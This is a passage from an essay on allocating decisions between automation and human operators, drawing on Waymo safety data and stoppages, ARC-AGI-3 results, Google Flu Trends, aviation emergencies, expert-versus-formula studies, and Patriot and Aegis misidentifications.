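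Hawkins's *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* reports that some safety advocates called an earlier version of Waymo's data incomplete. The company's own researchers led the work on the method, although they published it in peer-reviewed journals and release the data for others to check. The human average used for comparison also includes drunk and exhausted drivers and people in old cars without modern safety equipment. A sober taxi driver in a new car would be a stricter comparison, but Waymo points out that nobody publishes the mileage needed to calculate that driver's crash rate. To match Waymo, such drivers would need to have serious crashes about a twentieth as often as the average driver.

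The comparison also covers some conditions better than others. None of the cities has much snow, the method does not adjust for the time of day, and the human figures leave out freeways. Focal News' *Waymo Halts Robotaxi Service Across Bay Area as Powerful Storm Floods Streets* (2026) reports that California regulators barred the company's cars from freeways on 17 November after a series of safety incidents. When Waymo suspends its service in a storm, it avoids some of the hardest miles, while the human average still includes people who drive through it. The 271 million miles are also just short of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock required even of a fleet with no deaths, so it is too early for a firm comparison of deaths alone.

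Even with these reservations, the record is strong evidence against a simple reading of Cummings's second premise. A busy street is about as changeable a setting as she could have had in mind, and high automation has made driving there safer. But the figures cover only crashes, so they leave out a car that stops in the middle of a junction for an hour unless something hits it.

### Three stoppages in San Francisco

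On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and put out many traffic lights. Waymo had planned for dark traffic lights. Its cars treat them as four-way stops, where drivers take turns, and Waymo says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But at some junctions, cars sent requests for remote staff to confirm that it was safe to go. So many requests arrived at once that the staff fell behind, and cars waited in the road, adding to the congestion. Waymo suspended the service that evening.

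An example with invented numbers shows how suddenly this can happen. Suppose 800 cars each ask for help once every four hours, and each request takes one person a minute to answer. That makes 200 requests an hour, and ten people can answer 600. Now suppose that dark junctions make each moving car ask every ten minutes. The staff can still release only ten cars a minute, and each drives for ten minutes before it asks again. Soon about 100 cars are moving at any time and 700 are waiting, each for about 70 minutes.

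The cars in this example detect that something is unusual, and every answer they eventually receive may be correct. The failure occurs because the team answering them was sized for ordinary days. If each car asked only once every two hours, the same ten people could keep up. Waymo's remedy was likewise meant to reduce requests. The company said it had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and would now give the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also said it would revise its emergency procedures.

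The second stoppage followed the fireworks at the Golden Gate Bridge on 4 July 2026. Dozens of cars became stuck in heavy traffic near the Presidio, and some ran out of power and had to wait for a tow truck, according to The Machine Record's *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*. *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that some had stood still for as long as 20 minutes, and that angry drivers who got out to shout at them found nobody at the wheel. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, and Waymo employees and the fire department took several hours to get into the jam and clear the cars. Two cars also drove over lit fireworks, and at least one caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

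Waymo seems to have had no plan for a traffic jam long enough to drain many of its cars' batteries in the same few streets. Traffic jams and crowds leaving a fireworks display are both predictable, and the cars could deal with them on an ordinary evening. Waymo said that congestion had disrupted normal operations, but it is unclear what the company changed in the cars as a result.

Heavy rain flooded parts of San Francisco on 18 November 2026, up to three feet deep in places (Slashdot, *Several Waymo Self-Driving Cars Stalled in Traffic as San Francisco's Streets Flooded*, 2026). This time Waymo's staff had followed the forecast and reduced the number of cars beforehand (The Machine Record, *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026*). One of the remaining cars still blocked a flooded junction on Oak Street, and another broke down on Bayshore Boulevard. Several cars caused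 traffic jams because they could not find a way through the water (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). The company suspended the service at about 11 a.m.

The next storm was due five days later, along with unusually high tides. Waymo's cars had not become any better at driving through floods, but the company had learned to keep them off the road. The city's mayor announced that Waymo had agreed to suspend the service before the storm arrived (St. Clair, 2026, *SF mayor says Waymo agrees to pause service Monday ahead of storm*). The pause began at 4 a.m. on 23 November and had no fixed end (Barmann, 2026, *Monday Morning Headlines*).

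In December and November, people did the learning. Software has one large advantage at this stage. An update reaches every car in the fleet, whereas other drivers learn nothing from a human driver who copes badly with a dark junction, but until the update arrives, every car has the same weakness.

### Weighing crashes against stoppages

The crash record is a reason to automate more traffic and the stoppages are a reason for caution, so it helps to compare the two in dollars. If a stoppage delays 2,000 people by two hours each, and an hour of delay costs $30, the stoppage costs $120,000. If a serious crash costs $1 million, avoiding 55 of them, as Waymo's cars did, saves $55 million, which is about the cost of 460 stoppages. These costs are invented, but they would have to be very different for three stoppages to outweigh the injuries avoided.

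This average leaves out two things. First, the benefit of fewer crashes grows in proportion to the miles driven, but the harm from a stoppage may grow faster than the fleet. Other drivers can get around ten stranded cars, but perhaps not a thousand. Second, a stoppage could coincide with an earthquake or a wildfire. Standing still is often safe for one car, but a whole fleet stopped on the only road out of a neighbourhood could block ambulances and people trying to escape.

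Suspending the service also carries a risk, since many passengers will travel in cars with human drivers instead. In San Francisco, average drivers have 0.39 serious crashes per million miles, compared with 0.02 for Waymo. If a pause moves 200,000 miles a day to human drivers, it leads to about 0.07 extra serious crashes a day, or one every two weeks. This assumes the difference is the same in bad weather, which nobody can check from the published figures. A week-long suspension for a flood may be justified, but a city that demanded a pause for every shower would probably have more injuries.

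Here too, a designer has to apply Cummings's rule to each function separately. Steering through traffic is a varied task, and the machine does it well at a high level of automation. Deciding whether the fleet should be on the road during a storm or a power cut is a separate function. There is far less data behind that decision, and it affects every car at once. In November, people made it hours in advance.

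### Games without instructions

Robotaxis rarely show whether they can invent a response, because their best option is usually to stop and ask for help. The ARC-AGI-3 benchmark tests that ability more directly, with 135 simple video games that come without instructions. The player has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people playing the game for the first time.

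The newest models score close to 100% on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. *Results*, published by ARC Prize, the non-profit that runs the benchmark, lists November 2026 scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.1% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.7% for Claude Fable 5.2. In September, GPT-6.2's predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra turned what it saw into compact logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of the game and plan its moves.

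The results depend heavily on how much of its earlier work a model can keep. In the standard set-up, the model keeps only the notes it writes. In the other set-up, which ARC Prize calls a provider adapter, it also keeps its earlier reasoning, and the software condenses the history when it gets too long. Faisal (2026) compares the two in *ARC Prize 2026*. The table also includes the highest score ARC Prize lists for Claude Fable 5.2.

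| Model | Standard set-up | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that agents do best when they remember what they have done. An agent that forgets why it ruled out an idea may try it again.

An automated system can store what it learns in files outside its weights. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an agent based on an open model that tests its guesses about a game with short series of actions. It then records the rules it has confirmed, the guesses it has rejected and any reusable scripts. These files remain available when the model's working text fills up and has to start afresh. Without training on the test games, the system scored 75.56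 on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours. Such files are useful to an organisation because a person can read what the agent has learned and correct it.

The human baseline here is open to dispute. In *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize says that it tested 458 people and that people can solve every game. But momom2, a critic on an internet forum, objects in *momom2's shortform* that a game can enter the benchmark if only two players out of ten succeed. The baseline then comes only from those who succeeded. ARC Prize's documentation defines it as their median result by number of actions, or the slower of the two middle results if the number of players is even. If only two of ten people finish a level, the slower of them sets the human score of 100%, and the eight who failed have no effect on it. The objection is a good one, but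 it strengthens the case for the machines, because a model that matches this baseline has probably done better than the average person who tried.

Not all AI systems adapt as well as people, and cheaper models mostly fail the interactive games. Inkling 2 Small, released in November, scored 81.7% on the previous version of the benchmark, which consists of puzzles on a page, but only 2.55% on the games. A company that tests an expensive model and then installs a cheap one may lose the adaptability it was counting on.

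In the games, nothing happens until the player acts, and a wrong move means little more than another attempt. A gas operator with 20 seconds to cancel a shutdown cannot open a valve just to see what it does. The benchmark also does not test whether players notice that a situation is new, since they all know from the start that the game is unfamiliar. At the gas plant, the hard part may be suspecting that a normal-looking alarm signals a new kind of event.

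*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models, including the two in its title, on tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees. The best agents can work out an unfamiliar system if they have time, a memory and a safe place to experiment, but a designer should not assume they will do as well without these.

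### When a simpler rule adapts better

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for simple rules as another alternative to complex machines, besides human judgment. In his book *How to Stay Smart in a Smart World* (2022), he proposes that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with plenty of data. In uncertain situations, he expects simple rules to do as well or better.

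The reason is partly mathematical. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

expected error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is the error a method makes because it is too simple to fit the facts. Variance is the error it makes by fitting the accidents of the particular data it learned from. Noise is whatever nobody could have predicted. A complex model has less bias but usually more variance. More data reduces the variance if the world is stable, so complexity helps there. But when the world keeps changing, much of the old data describes conditions that no longer exist, and a model that has fitted every detail of them can be wrong in more ways.

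Google Flu Trends is Gigerenzer's best-known example. Google launched it in 2008 to estimate what share of visits to US doctors were for flu-like illness. Official figures arrived late, while people search the web as soon as they feel ill. The engineers took 50 million common search terms and picked the 45 that best tracked past flu seasons. In the spring of 2009, swine flu broke out outside the usual season, and the system underestimated it. It had learned which searches accompany flu in winter. The engineers revised the model and used more terms, but from August 2011 it overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

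*Transparent modeling of influenza incidence* (Katsikopoulos, Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2022) compared Google Flu Trends with a rule that anyone could apply. The rule predicts that this week's share of flu-related doctor visits will equal the most recent share reported. From 2007 to 2015, the rule was wrong by an average of 0.20 percentage points, compared with 0.38 for Google Flu Trends.

The rule adapts to an unusual outbreak because each new report replaces the old one, even though it cannot detect the outbreak or work out a response. When swine flu arrived out of season, the rule was a little late, and the next report corrected it. Google's model had no such correction built in and could stay wrong for months.

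The flu example is only limited evidence against complex systems, because flu usually changes slowly from week to week, which makes the latest figure a good guide to the next one. A rule based on the latest figure would be useless for predicting what a cyclist will do at a junction. Waymo's complex software has done well in city traffic, which is neither well defined nor very stable. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) also found that combining Google's estimates with the delayed official figures gave better forecasts than either did alone. Google's mistake was arguably to leave out recent data rather than to use a complicated model. The simple rule also requires someone to keep counting visits to the doctor.

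Gigerenzer's argument still exposes a gap in Cummings's rule, which covers only the choice between more automation and more human control in a changing setting. Sometimes a simpler automated system is better, with no added human control. If the gas plant's trained model becomes unreliable because the plant has changed its gas, the engineers could install a rule that stops the compressor whenever two of three detectors pass a fixed limit, instead of giving every decision back to the operator. The rule would raise more false alarms than a good model, but it would not depend on patterns from the old gas.

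Waymo could treat floods the same way, with a rule that sends every car back to the depot when the rainfall forecast passes a certain level. The cars would not have to judge the depth of water on Oak Street or send a thousand questions to the remote staff. The rule would also keep cars off the road on some days when the streets stay dry. Waymo could estimate how often by applying the rule to past forecasts and floods, as the researchers applied theirs to past flu reports.

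## How people respond to the unexpected when time is long or short

Cummings's third premise is that people handle unanticipated events better than machines do. People decided hours before the November storm to take Waymo's cars off the road. A pilot who loses an engine during take-off has a second or two to react. People may adapt well when they have hours but badly when they have seconds, so the speed of their decisions matters as well as the quality.

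### Rescues that leave no record

Accident statistics make people look like the weakest part of aviation because they leave out the flights on which pilots handle a malfunction and land safely. Holbrook and Null, two researchers at NASA, cite studies that implicate human error in up to 80% of aviation accidents. They also cite observations of ordinary flights, 20% of which required the pilots to manage a malfunction. Almost all such flights land safely, so nobody investigates them.

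Safety databases contain the flights that went wrong and leave out most of the ones that a pilot put right. Pilots and air traffic controllers rarely report such rescues, because they regard coping with disruption as part of the job. Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019), in *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, compare this gap to the reverse problem in the Second World War, when the Allies could examine only the aircraft that returned. The Allies planned to add armour where these aircraft had the most bullet holes. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where they had no holes, because the aircraft hit there had not come back.

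Aviation Week's *A New Approach To Resilient Performance In Aviation Safety* reports Holbrook's estimate that jet crews around the world handled malfunctions safely nearly 49 million times from 2007 to 2016, or 157,000 times for every accident that involved human error. (A fifth of the article's 266 million flights would be 53 million, but the difference hardly matters here.) If more than one in 157,000 of those malfunctions would have ended in an accident without the pilots, pilots prevented more accidents than their errors contributed to. That is very likely true of aircraft designed to have pilots.

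Nobody knows how many of the 49 million malfunctions required more than following the right checklist, which a computer could also do, so they don't show that people adapt better than machines. The fair comparison is with an airliner designed to fly without a crew, and none has a safety record yet.

Flight data also show how often people depart from the plan, but seldom why. Holbrook and colleagues cite an analysis of more than 10 million arrivals at 32 US airports, in which only 12.4% of flights kept fully to the published route and heights. Many of the others may have deviated for good reasons, such as avoiding a thunderstorm. An automated system that followed the published procedure exactly would fly differently from about seven in eight of these flights.

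### Two hours in a damaged aircraft

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 burst at 7,000 feet, a few minutes after the aircraft left Singapore with 469 people on board. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA, overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), debris from the engine seriously damaged the aircraft's structure and systems.

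A computer on the flight deck displayed warnings, each with instructions. The crew circled near the airport and worked through the messages for 50 minutes while new ones kept appearing. One instruction was to transfer fuel between tanks. Five pilots were on the flight deck because two senior captains were there to carry out assessments. They discussed the instruction and decided to ignore it, which was correct because the debris had damaged the fuel system. The captain then tested how the aircraft handled at low speed and landed it an hour and 50 minutes after the engine burst, with nobody hurt.

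This is a good example of the adaptability that Cummings had in mind. The computer's instructions depended on the tanks being sound, which the pilots had reason to doubt. But the crew had unusually good conditions, with plenty of time, three extra pilots and an aircraft that could still hold its altitude.

Chandra, Sparko and Kendra (2023), in *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures, Malfunctions, and Systems Not Functioning*, compared this flight with four other accidents that the FAA had selected. One of them, Qantas Flight 72, shows that people can sometimes respond well to an event without understanding it. The A330 pitched down off Western Australia, and its captain never worked out what was wrong, but he noticed that the first officer's instruments were working normally and flew by those.

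Two of the others were the 737 MAX crashes, which happened about 11 and 5 minutes into the flights. Chandra and colleagues observed that these crews had little time and were less experienced than those in the other three accidents. Five hand-picked accidents are too few to separate the effects of experience and time, and the MAX crews also had to counteract a system that kept pushing the nose down.

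The MAX in the first crash had developed the same fault on its previous flight, the evening before. The captain on that flight compared the two sets of instruments, flew by hand, and cut the power to the motor that was moving the tail, and the aircraft reached its destination. The next crew did not find a workable response, so knowing that people are in control is not enough to predict what will happen in an emergency.

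Pilots did less well in a larger set of cases. Chandra and colleagues describe a study by Barbara Burian and Immanuel Barshi of 107 emergencies and abnormal events reported by crews to a confidential US database, only 25 of which the crews had handled well. Crews generally resolved the emergencies they had trained for, but were often poorly prepared for the ones that actually occurred. The figure probably understates their ability, since crews have more reason to file a report when something has gone badly.

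### When experts overrule a formula

Psychologists were comparing people with simple formulas long before AI models existed. In *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 studies in which experts and formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as whether a prisoner would reoffend after release. The formulas did at least as well in nearly all of them. In *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), William Grove and colleagues made the same comparison across 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The formulas were clearly more accurate than the experts in nearly half of the studies, about as accurate in nearly half, and clearly less accurate in only eight.

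Most of these studies concern familiar cases, in which an expert sees another patient or prisoner much like the last, so they are strong evidence for automating such predictions but weaker evidence about unanticipated events. Meehl himself described an exception, in which a formula gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema on Friday. Someone who knows that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula, because it has no variable for broken legs.

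The difficulty is that people see broken legs where there are none. Suppose a formula makes 1,000 yes-or-no decisions and gets 800 right. A reviewer who overrules 100 of them at random will correct about 20 mistakes and spoil about 80 good decisions. To do any good, the reviewer has to pick cases in which the formula is wrong more than half the time. If the formula is right 99% of the time, random overrides will correct one mistake for every 99 they introduce, so the reviewer must be far more selective. The better the machine, the stronger the reason for overruling it has to be. (This assumes that both kinds of mistake cost the same. If one is much worse, the reviewer can afford to be wrong more often in the safer direction.)

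Studies of real overrides fit this pattern. Robert Fildes and colleagues examined more than 60,000 sales forecasts at four companies where staff could adjust the computer's figures (*Effective Forecasting and Judgmental Adjustments*, 2009). The adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the companies. Small adjustments often made the forecast worse, while large ones helped most, perhaps because staff usually had a specific reason for them, such as a planned promotion.

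In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that gave job applicants a test. Managers who more often overruled the test results hired people who left sooner. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang found that 90% of the US bail judges they studied did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, while the other 10% did better. The judge in Dane County did better against that county's simple risk score, so the result depends on the algorithm as well as the judge.

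People therefore add the most when they have a specific fact that the machine lacks. The Qantas pilots had one when they refused to transfer the fuel. In 1954, any fact outside the formula's short list of variables qualified. A 2026 language model can revise its prediction based on a note about a broken leg, so the human advantage has shrunk to information the model doesn't receive. The operator at the gas plant can smell paint, but an AI agent will have that information only if somebody has recorded the painters' visit.

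### How long a response takes

Bail judges and sales forecasters can take their time, but operators often cannot. Sherry (2025) defines the available window as the time between the event that calls for action and the resulting hazard. The operator has to fit three things into it:

response time = detection time + reaction time + machine response time

Detection includes both noticing the situation and understanding it. Machine response time is how long the equipment takes to carry out a command, such as closing a valve.

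Measured response times are often longer than designers might hope. Chandra and colleagues describe an experiment in which private pilots flew a simulated light aircraft whose autopilot began to push the nose steadily upwards. The pilots took an average of 10.5 seconds to respond. They then needed another 35 seconds on average to pull the circuit breaker that stopped the fault, and the slowest took 110 seconds. FAA guidance for testing airliners allows three seconds between recognising an autopilot malfunction in cruise and correcting it. This excludes the time the pilot takes to recognise the problem, which may be the slowest part.

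A quick response can also be too weak. In a 1986 study that Chandra and colleagues cite, pilots reacted to a ground-proximity warning within about five seconds, but many then raised the nose too slowly to have cleared the terrain.

US Airways Flight 1549 shows how much difference even half a minute can make. In January 2009 the aircraft hit a flock of geese about 2,800 feet above New York and lost nearly all thrust from both engines. The captain landed on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people survived. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* credits the crew's decisions and some luck, since the aircraft happened to carry rafts that the flight did not require and rescuers were close by.

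The crew had a checklist for losing both engines, but Airbus had written it for failures above 20,000 feet, where aircraft spend most of their time. Airbus told the NTSB that it had not considered a version for low altitude. The checklist required a speed that the aircraft could not reach and included 30-second waits. The pilots did what they could of the first part but never got to the part about landing on water. The captain started a backup generator well before reaching that step in the checklist.

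Investigators had pilots fly the same emergency in a simulator. When the pilots turned towards an airport immediately, they landed safely in 8 of 15 attempts. In one further attempt they waited 35 seconds, to allow for the time a real crew would need to understand what had happened, and did not reach the runway. A computer that recognised the problem at once might therefore have been able to reach a runway when the crew could not. The river was still the better choice, because turning back was what the captain called an "irrevocable choice", seven of the immediate turns failed, and a crash in New York could have killed people on the ground.

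The earlier comparison of the gas plant's operator and its machine can also account for time. If the operator responds in time to a share s of events and handles a share q of those correctly, the operator succeeds in s × q of all events. In the invented example, the operator caught 70% of unfamiliar leaks and the machine caught 10%. If the 70% assumes enough time, the operator remains better as long as s is above about 14%. If the machine caught half of the unfamiliar leaks, s would have to be above about 71%. For familiar leaks, the machine is better however much time the operator has, because it caught 99% of them and the operator caught 90%.

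### Familiarity and time together

Decisions can be sorted by whether the event is familiar and whether a person can respond in time. An event is familiar here if somebody has prepared a response to it.

| | A person can respond in time | A person cannot respond in time |
|---|---|---|
| **Familiar event** | A pump fails in cruise, and the crew follows the checklist | An engine fails just before the take-off decision speed |
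| **Unfamiliar event** | A burst engine damages many systems, but the aircraft can still hold its altitude | An air-defence computer labels a friendly aircraft as an incoming missile |

Either a person or a machine could handle the failed pump, and the choice depends on error rates and costs. A machine has the advantage in the engine failure during take-off because it needs no time to think and somebody has already worked out the response. The damaged A380 is the strongest case for relying on people, though AI agents may become serious competitors because they can read a thousand pages of manuals in the time a pilot takes to find one page. A person is too slow to deal with the mislabelled aircraft, and a machine may be wrong about it.

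Chandra and colleagues describe a 1979 study for the US Air Force that included a group of events between the familiar and the unfamiliar. People can foresee these events but cannot decide on the response in advance, for instance because several things might fail together. The Hudson landing belongs in this group. The pilots had trained for engine failures, and for landing on water with one engine working, but not for losing both engines at low altitude.

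### The last seconds before take-off

The decision speed, V1, is the highest speed at which a pilot can take the first action to stop and still stay on the runway, so a pilot who starts deciding at V1 is too late. According to Code7700, a reference site for pilots, V1 comes after the time allowed for noticing an engine failure and reacting to it. US rules also add the distance the aircraft covers in two seconds at V1, which is about 154 metres at 150 knots.

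In those last moments, Inagaki explains, the pilot has one or two seconds to recognise the alert, analyse the situation, decide whether it justifies stopping, and pull back the throttles. A burst tyre or a bird strike can produce symptoms like those of an engine failure. The pilot also has to interpret the message, because "engine failure" means "stop" below V1 and "go" above it.

A much simpler version of Inagaki's expected-loss model, with invented numbers, shows why the better decision-maker changes with speed. Suppose one alert in ten is false. The computer stops the aircraft at every alert, while the pilot recognises half of the false alerts but hesitates in one case in ten.

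| | Well below V1 | Just below V1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an unnecessary stop | 1 | 20 |
| Cost of hesitating | 0 | 100 |
| Expected cost if the computer decides | 0.1 | 2 |
| Expected cost if the pilot decides | 0.05 | 10.9 |

Well below V1, there is plenty of runway left, so hesitation does no harm and the pilot's ability to spot false alerts is useful. Just below V1, a pilot who hesitates may run off the end of the runway. The pilot still spots half of the false alerts, but this prevents far less harm than hesitation causes. To match the computer, the pilot would have to hesitate in no more than about one case in 100.

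This is why authority should pass from pilot to computer as the aircraft approaches V1. The pilot's judgement is as good as before, but there is no time left to use it. Speed is also a convenient trigger because the aircraft measures it continuously. The pilot doesn't have to ask the computer for help, and a pilot with enough time to do so would hardly need it.

Inagaki, Takae and Moray (1999), in *Decision support information for takeoff safety in the human-centered automation*, also examined what would have to change if the pilot kept authority throughout. They tested a display that showed "Go" or "Abort" when an engine failed, so that the pilot did not have to interpret the alert. It worked better than a conventional warning, but decisions were still less accurate than when authority passed between pilot and computer.

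Parasuraman and Byrne (2002) draw the general conclusion from Inagaki's analysis that control should go to the automation when a person cannot respond effectively in the time available. This is sound advice if the automation has a good response ready. A computer that monitors the engines has one for an engine failure, but it has no information about a fuel truck that has driven onto the runway.

### Rescues by machine

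A fighter pilot who flies towards the ground may be unconscious, disoriented or concentrating on a target. The automatic ground-collision avoidance system responds the same way in each case. It compares the aircraft's predicted path with a map of the terrain and warns the pilot if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. It takes control only if the pilot does not pull up hard, then rolls the aircraft upright and climbs. Inagaki places the system at level 6.

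The US Air Force began installing the system on its F-16s in 2014 and credited it with saving about a dozen aircraft and their pilots over the following decade. In 2016, a trainee over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived more than 10,000 feet. His instructor was shouting at him over the radio to recover when the computer pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

The system acts as late as it safely can, because pilots fly low on purpose and would switch it off if it kept interfering. Waiting also makes the decision easier, because by the time the system acts, a pilot who was going to pull up would already have done so, and very few situations remain where climbing would be wrong.

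Civil aircraft now have a similar last resort. Garmin designed its Autoland system for when a pilot has collapsed. The system chooses an airport, announces the emergency by radio, and lands and stops the aircraft. It was first used in a real emergency in Colorado in December 2025, after a Beechcraft King Air lost cabin pressure. In a summary, the Royal Australian Air Force presents the landing as an example of automation that reduces risk and leaves people more room to decide.

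The two pilots on board were conscious and had put on oxygen masks. The system had switched itself on when the cabin pressure fell, and they chose not to switch it off because they were flying in icy cloud over mountains and did not know why the pressure had failed. So this single case does not show that the system can save people who cannot help themselves, although that is where it would be most valuable. In 2005 a Boeing 737 operated by Helios Airways failed to pressurise after leaving Cyprus, and its pilots lost consciousness. The autopilot flew on towards Athens and circled until the fuel ran out, and all 121 people on board died.

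The collision-avoidance system and Autoland do not have to diagnose the emergency. The aircraft needs to climb whether the pilot is unconscious or distracted, and landing soon is a good response to most causes of pressure loss. An event with an unfamiliar cause can therefore have a familiar response. In such cases, a fairly simple machine can handle an event that nobody specifically planned for, so automation does better than Cummings's rule predicts.

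### Thirty minutes without an operator

Designers can also change how much time people have. The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania began when a relief valve stuck open and cooling water escaped. Emergency pumps automatically began to replace it. Within a few minutes, the operators cut the flow back because a misleading instrument reading made them think there was too much water in the system. Part of the reactor core melted. If the operators had left the pumps alone, the damage would probably have been minor.

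Nuclear designers in Germany and several other countries follow a thirty-minute rule. They must show that the plant can handle the accidents it was designed for without operator action during the first 30 minutes. For the EPR, a European reactor type, they also had to allow an hour before anyone would need to work a valve or switch outside the control room. A US standard, ANSI/ANS-58.8, sets minimum times before a designer may count on an operator's action.

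Under these rules, operators may act sooner, but the plant must not depend on their doing so. Automatic systems shut down the reactor and keep it cool, bringing it close to a safe state while the operators find out what has happened. This automates the fast, familiar part of the accident and gives the operators enough time to think about the part that may be unfamiliar.

The operators may still have delicate work to do later. Inagaki describes a computer simulation of one such job, closing off a pipe after a tube bursts in a steam generator. He and his colleagues compared three levels of the automation scale: at level 5 the computer waits for approval, at level 6 it acts unless someone objects, and at level 7 it acts and then reports. The operators and the automation finished soonest on average at level 6, and the operators had the least mental work at level 7.

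The thirty-minute rule depends on having a response that is safe for half an hour. A nuclear plant has one for the accidents it was designed to handle, because shutting down and cooling the core is nearly always right. A missile battery has no such response, since both firing and waiting can kill people.

### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army's Patriot system detects, tracks and shoots down missiles and aircraft. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. On 2 April another Patriot killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Between these incidents, a US F-16 fired at a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

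The UK Ministry of Defence's board of inquiry reported in 2004 that the Patriot's computer had classified the descending Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. The Tornado's identification equipment was probably not working. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed they were under attack, and fired. The board found the criteria for recognising such missiles too broad, because they covered weapons from all over the world rather than the few that Iraq might have used. The crew's training had concentrated on reacting to threats rather than spotting false alarms. The battery was also waiting for communications equipment that might have given it a wider view. If the crew had held fire a little longer, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

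In 2005, the Defense Science Board, an expert panel of the US Defense Department, reviewed the Patriot's performance. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), the board concluded that a series of human and machine failures had combined, including an operating philosophy, displays and software that did not suit the mission. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond. The board also noted that coalition aircraft had flown about 41,000 sorties among some 60 Patriot units. With so many friendly aircraft in view, even a very rare misclassification was likely to happen eventually.

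Cummings's account of a ten-second veto suggests that the operators had too little time to stop the computer. That was a serious weakness, but it does not fully explain the incidents. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of them, and a person confirmed the attack on a wrongly identified target. This is level 5, where the system acts only with a person's approval, so replacing the veto with an approval button would not have solved the problem.

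A veto is useful only if the operator has information that the computer lacks. The Qantas pilots had doubts about the fuel tanks, but the Patriot crew had no similar reason to question their system. Their screen showed a missile, and they lacked the equipment that might have contradicted it. Ten seconds is enough time to press a button but not to call another unit and ask whether it has an aircraft in the area.

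The US Navy's Aegis system can do much the same as the Patriot, including firing without human input, but Kahn and colleagues explain that the Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors may work together to identify an aircraft, even when the system is in an automatic mode, and they learn in training that parts of the equipment may fail.

This did not prevent the USS Vincennes, one of the first ships with Aegis, from shooting down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, a much deadlier mistake that killed all 290 people on board. The Navy's investigation found that Aegis had worked properly. Its data showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting a civilian code, but the crew told the captain that a fighter was descending towards the ship. They were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time and had received warnings of an attack. The captain had about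 three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the aircraft and deciding to fire, several times as long as the Patriot crew had.

The Patriot crews believed incorrect information from their computer, while the Vincennes crew misread information that was correct. We cannot tell from these few incidents whether the Army's or the Navy's approach is safer, because the two forces fought in different wars and nobody has published how often each system correctly held its fire. But the incidents are evidence against the idea that moving a decision from a machine to a person makes it safer in a fast, confusing situation.

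Holding fire by default would have saved both aircraft, and it was a reasonable policy towards aircraft in 2003, when Iraq's air force hardly flew. It would have been riskier for the Vincennes, because fourteen months earlier the USS Stark had not fired at an approaching Iraqi jet, whose missiles killed 37 of the Stark's crew.

The remaining option is to do more of the work before the emergency begins. The Vincennes carried a list of airline flights, but a sailor who checked it in the darkened control room missed Flight 655, which was running 27 minutes late. A computer that matched every aircraft against the airlines' current schedules, and displayed the result before anyone asked, would not have used any of the captain's three minutes and 40 seconds.

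## What happens to the person left to supervise

A better display can show a captain the right information, but the captain still has to notice it, understand it and act on it. Cummings's fourth premise is that a person kept in the decision will be able to do this when needed, even if, like the gas plant's operator, they have not had to overrule the computer for years.

### Bainbridge's ironies

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder. She wrote mainly about chemical plants and other industrial processes. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate every task they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining tasks tend to be the difficult ones, and operators get little practice for them because the machine does the easy ones.

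Manual skill declines without practice. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new output level with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects repeatedly. After years of watching automatic controls, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one and be unable to tell whether swings on the gauge come from a fault or from clumsy corrections. Operators also tend to take over when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual.

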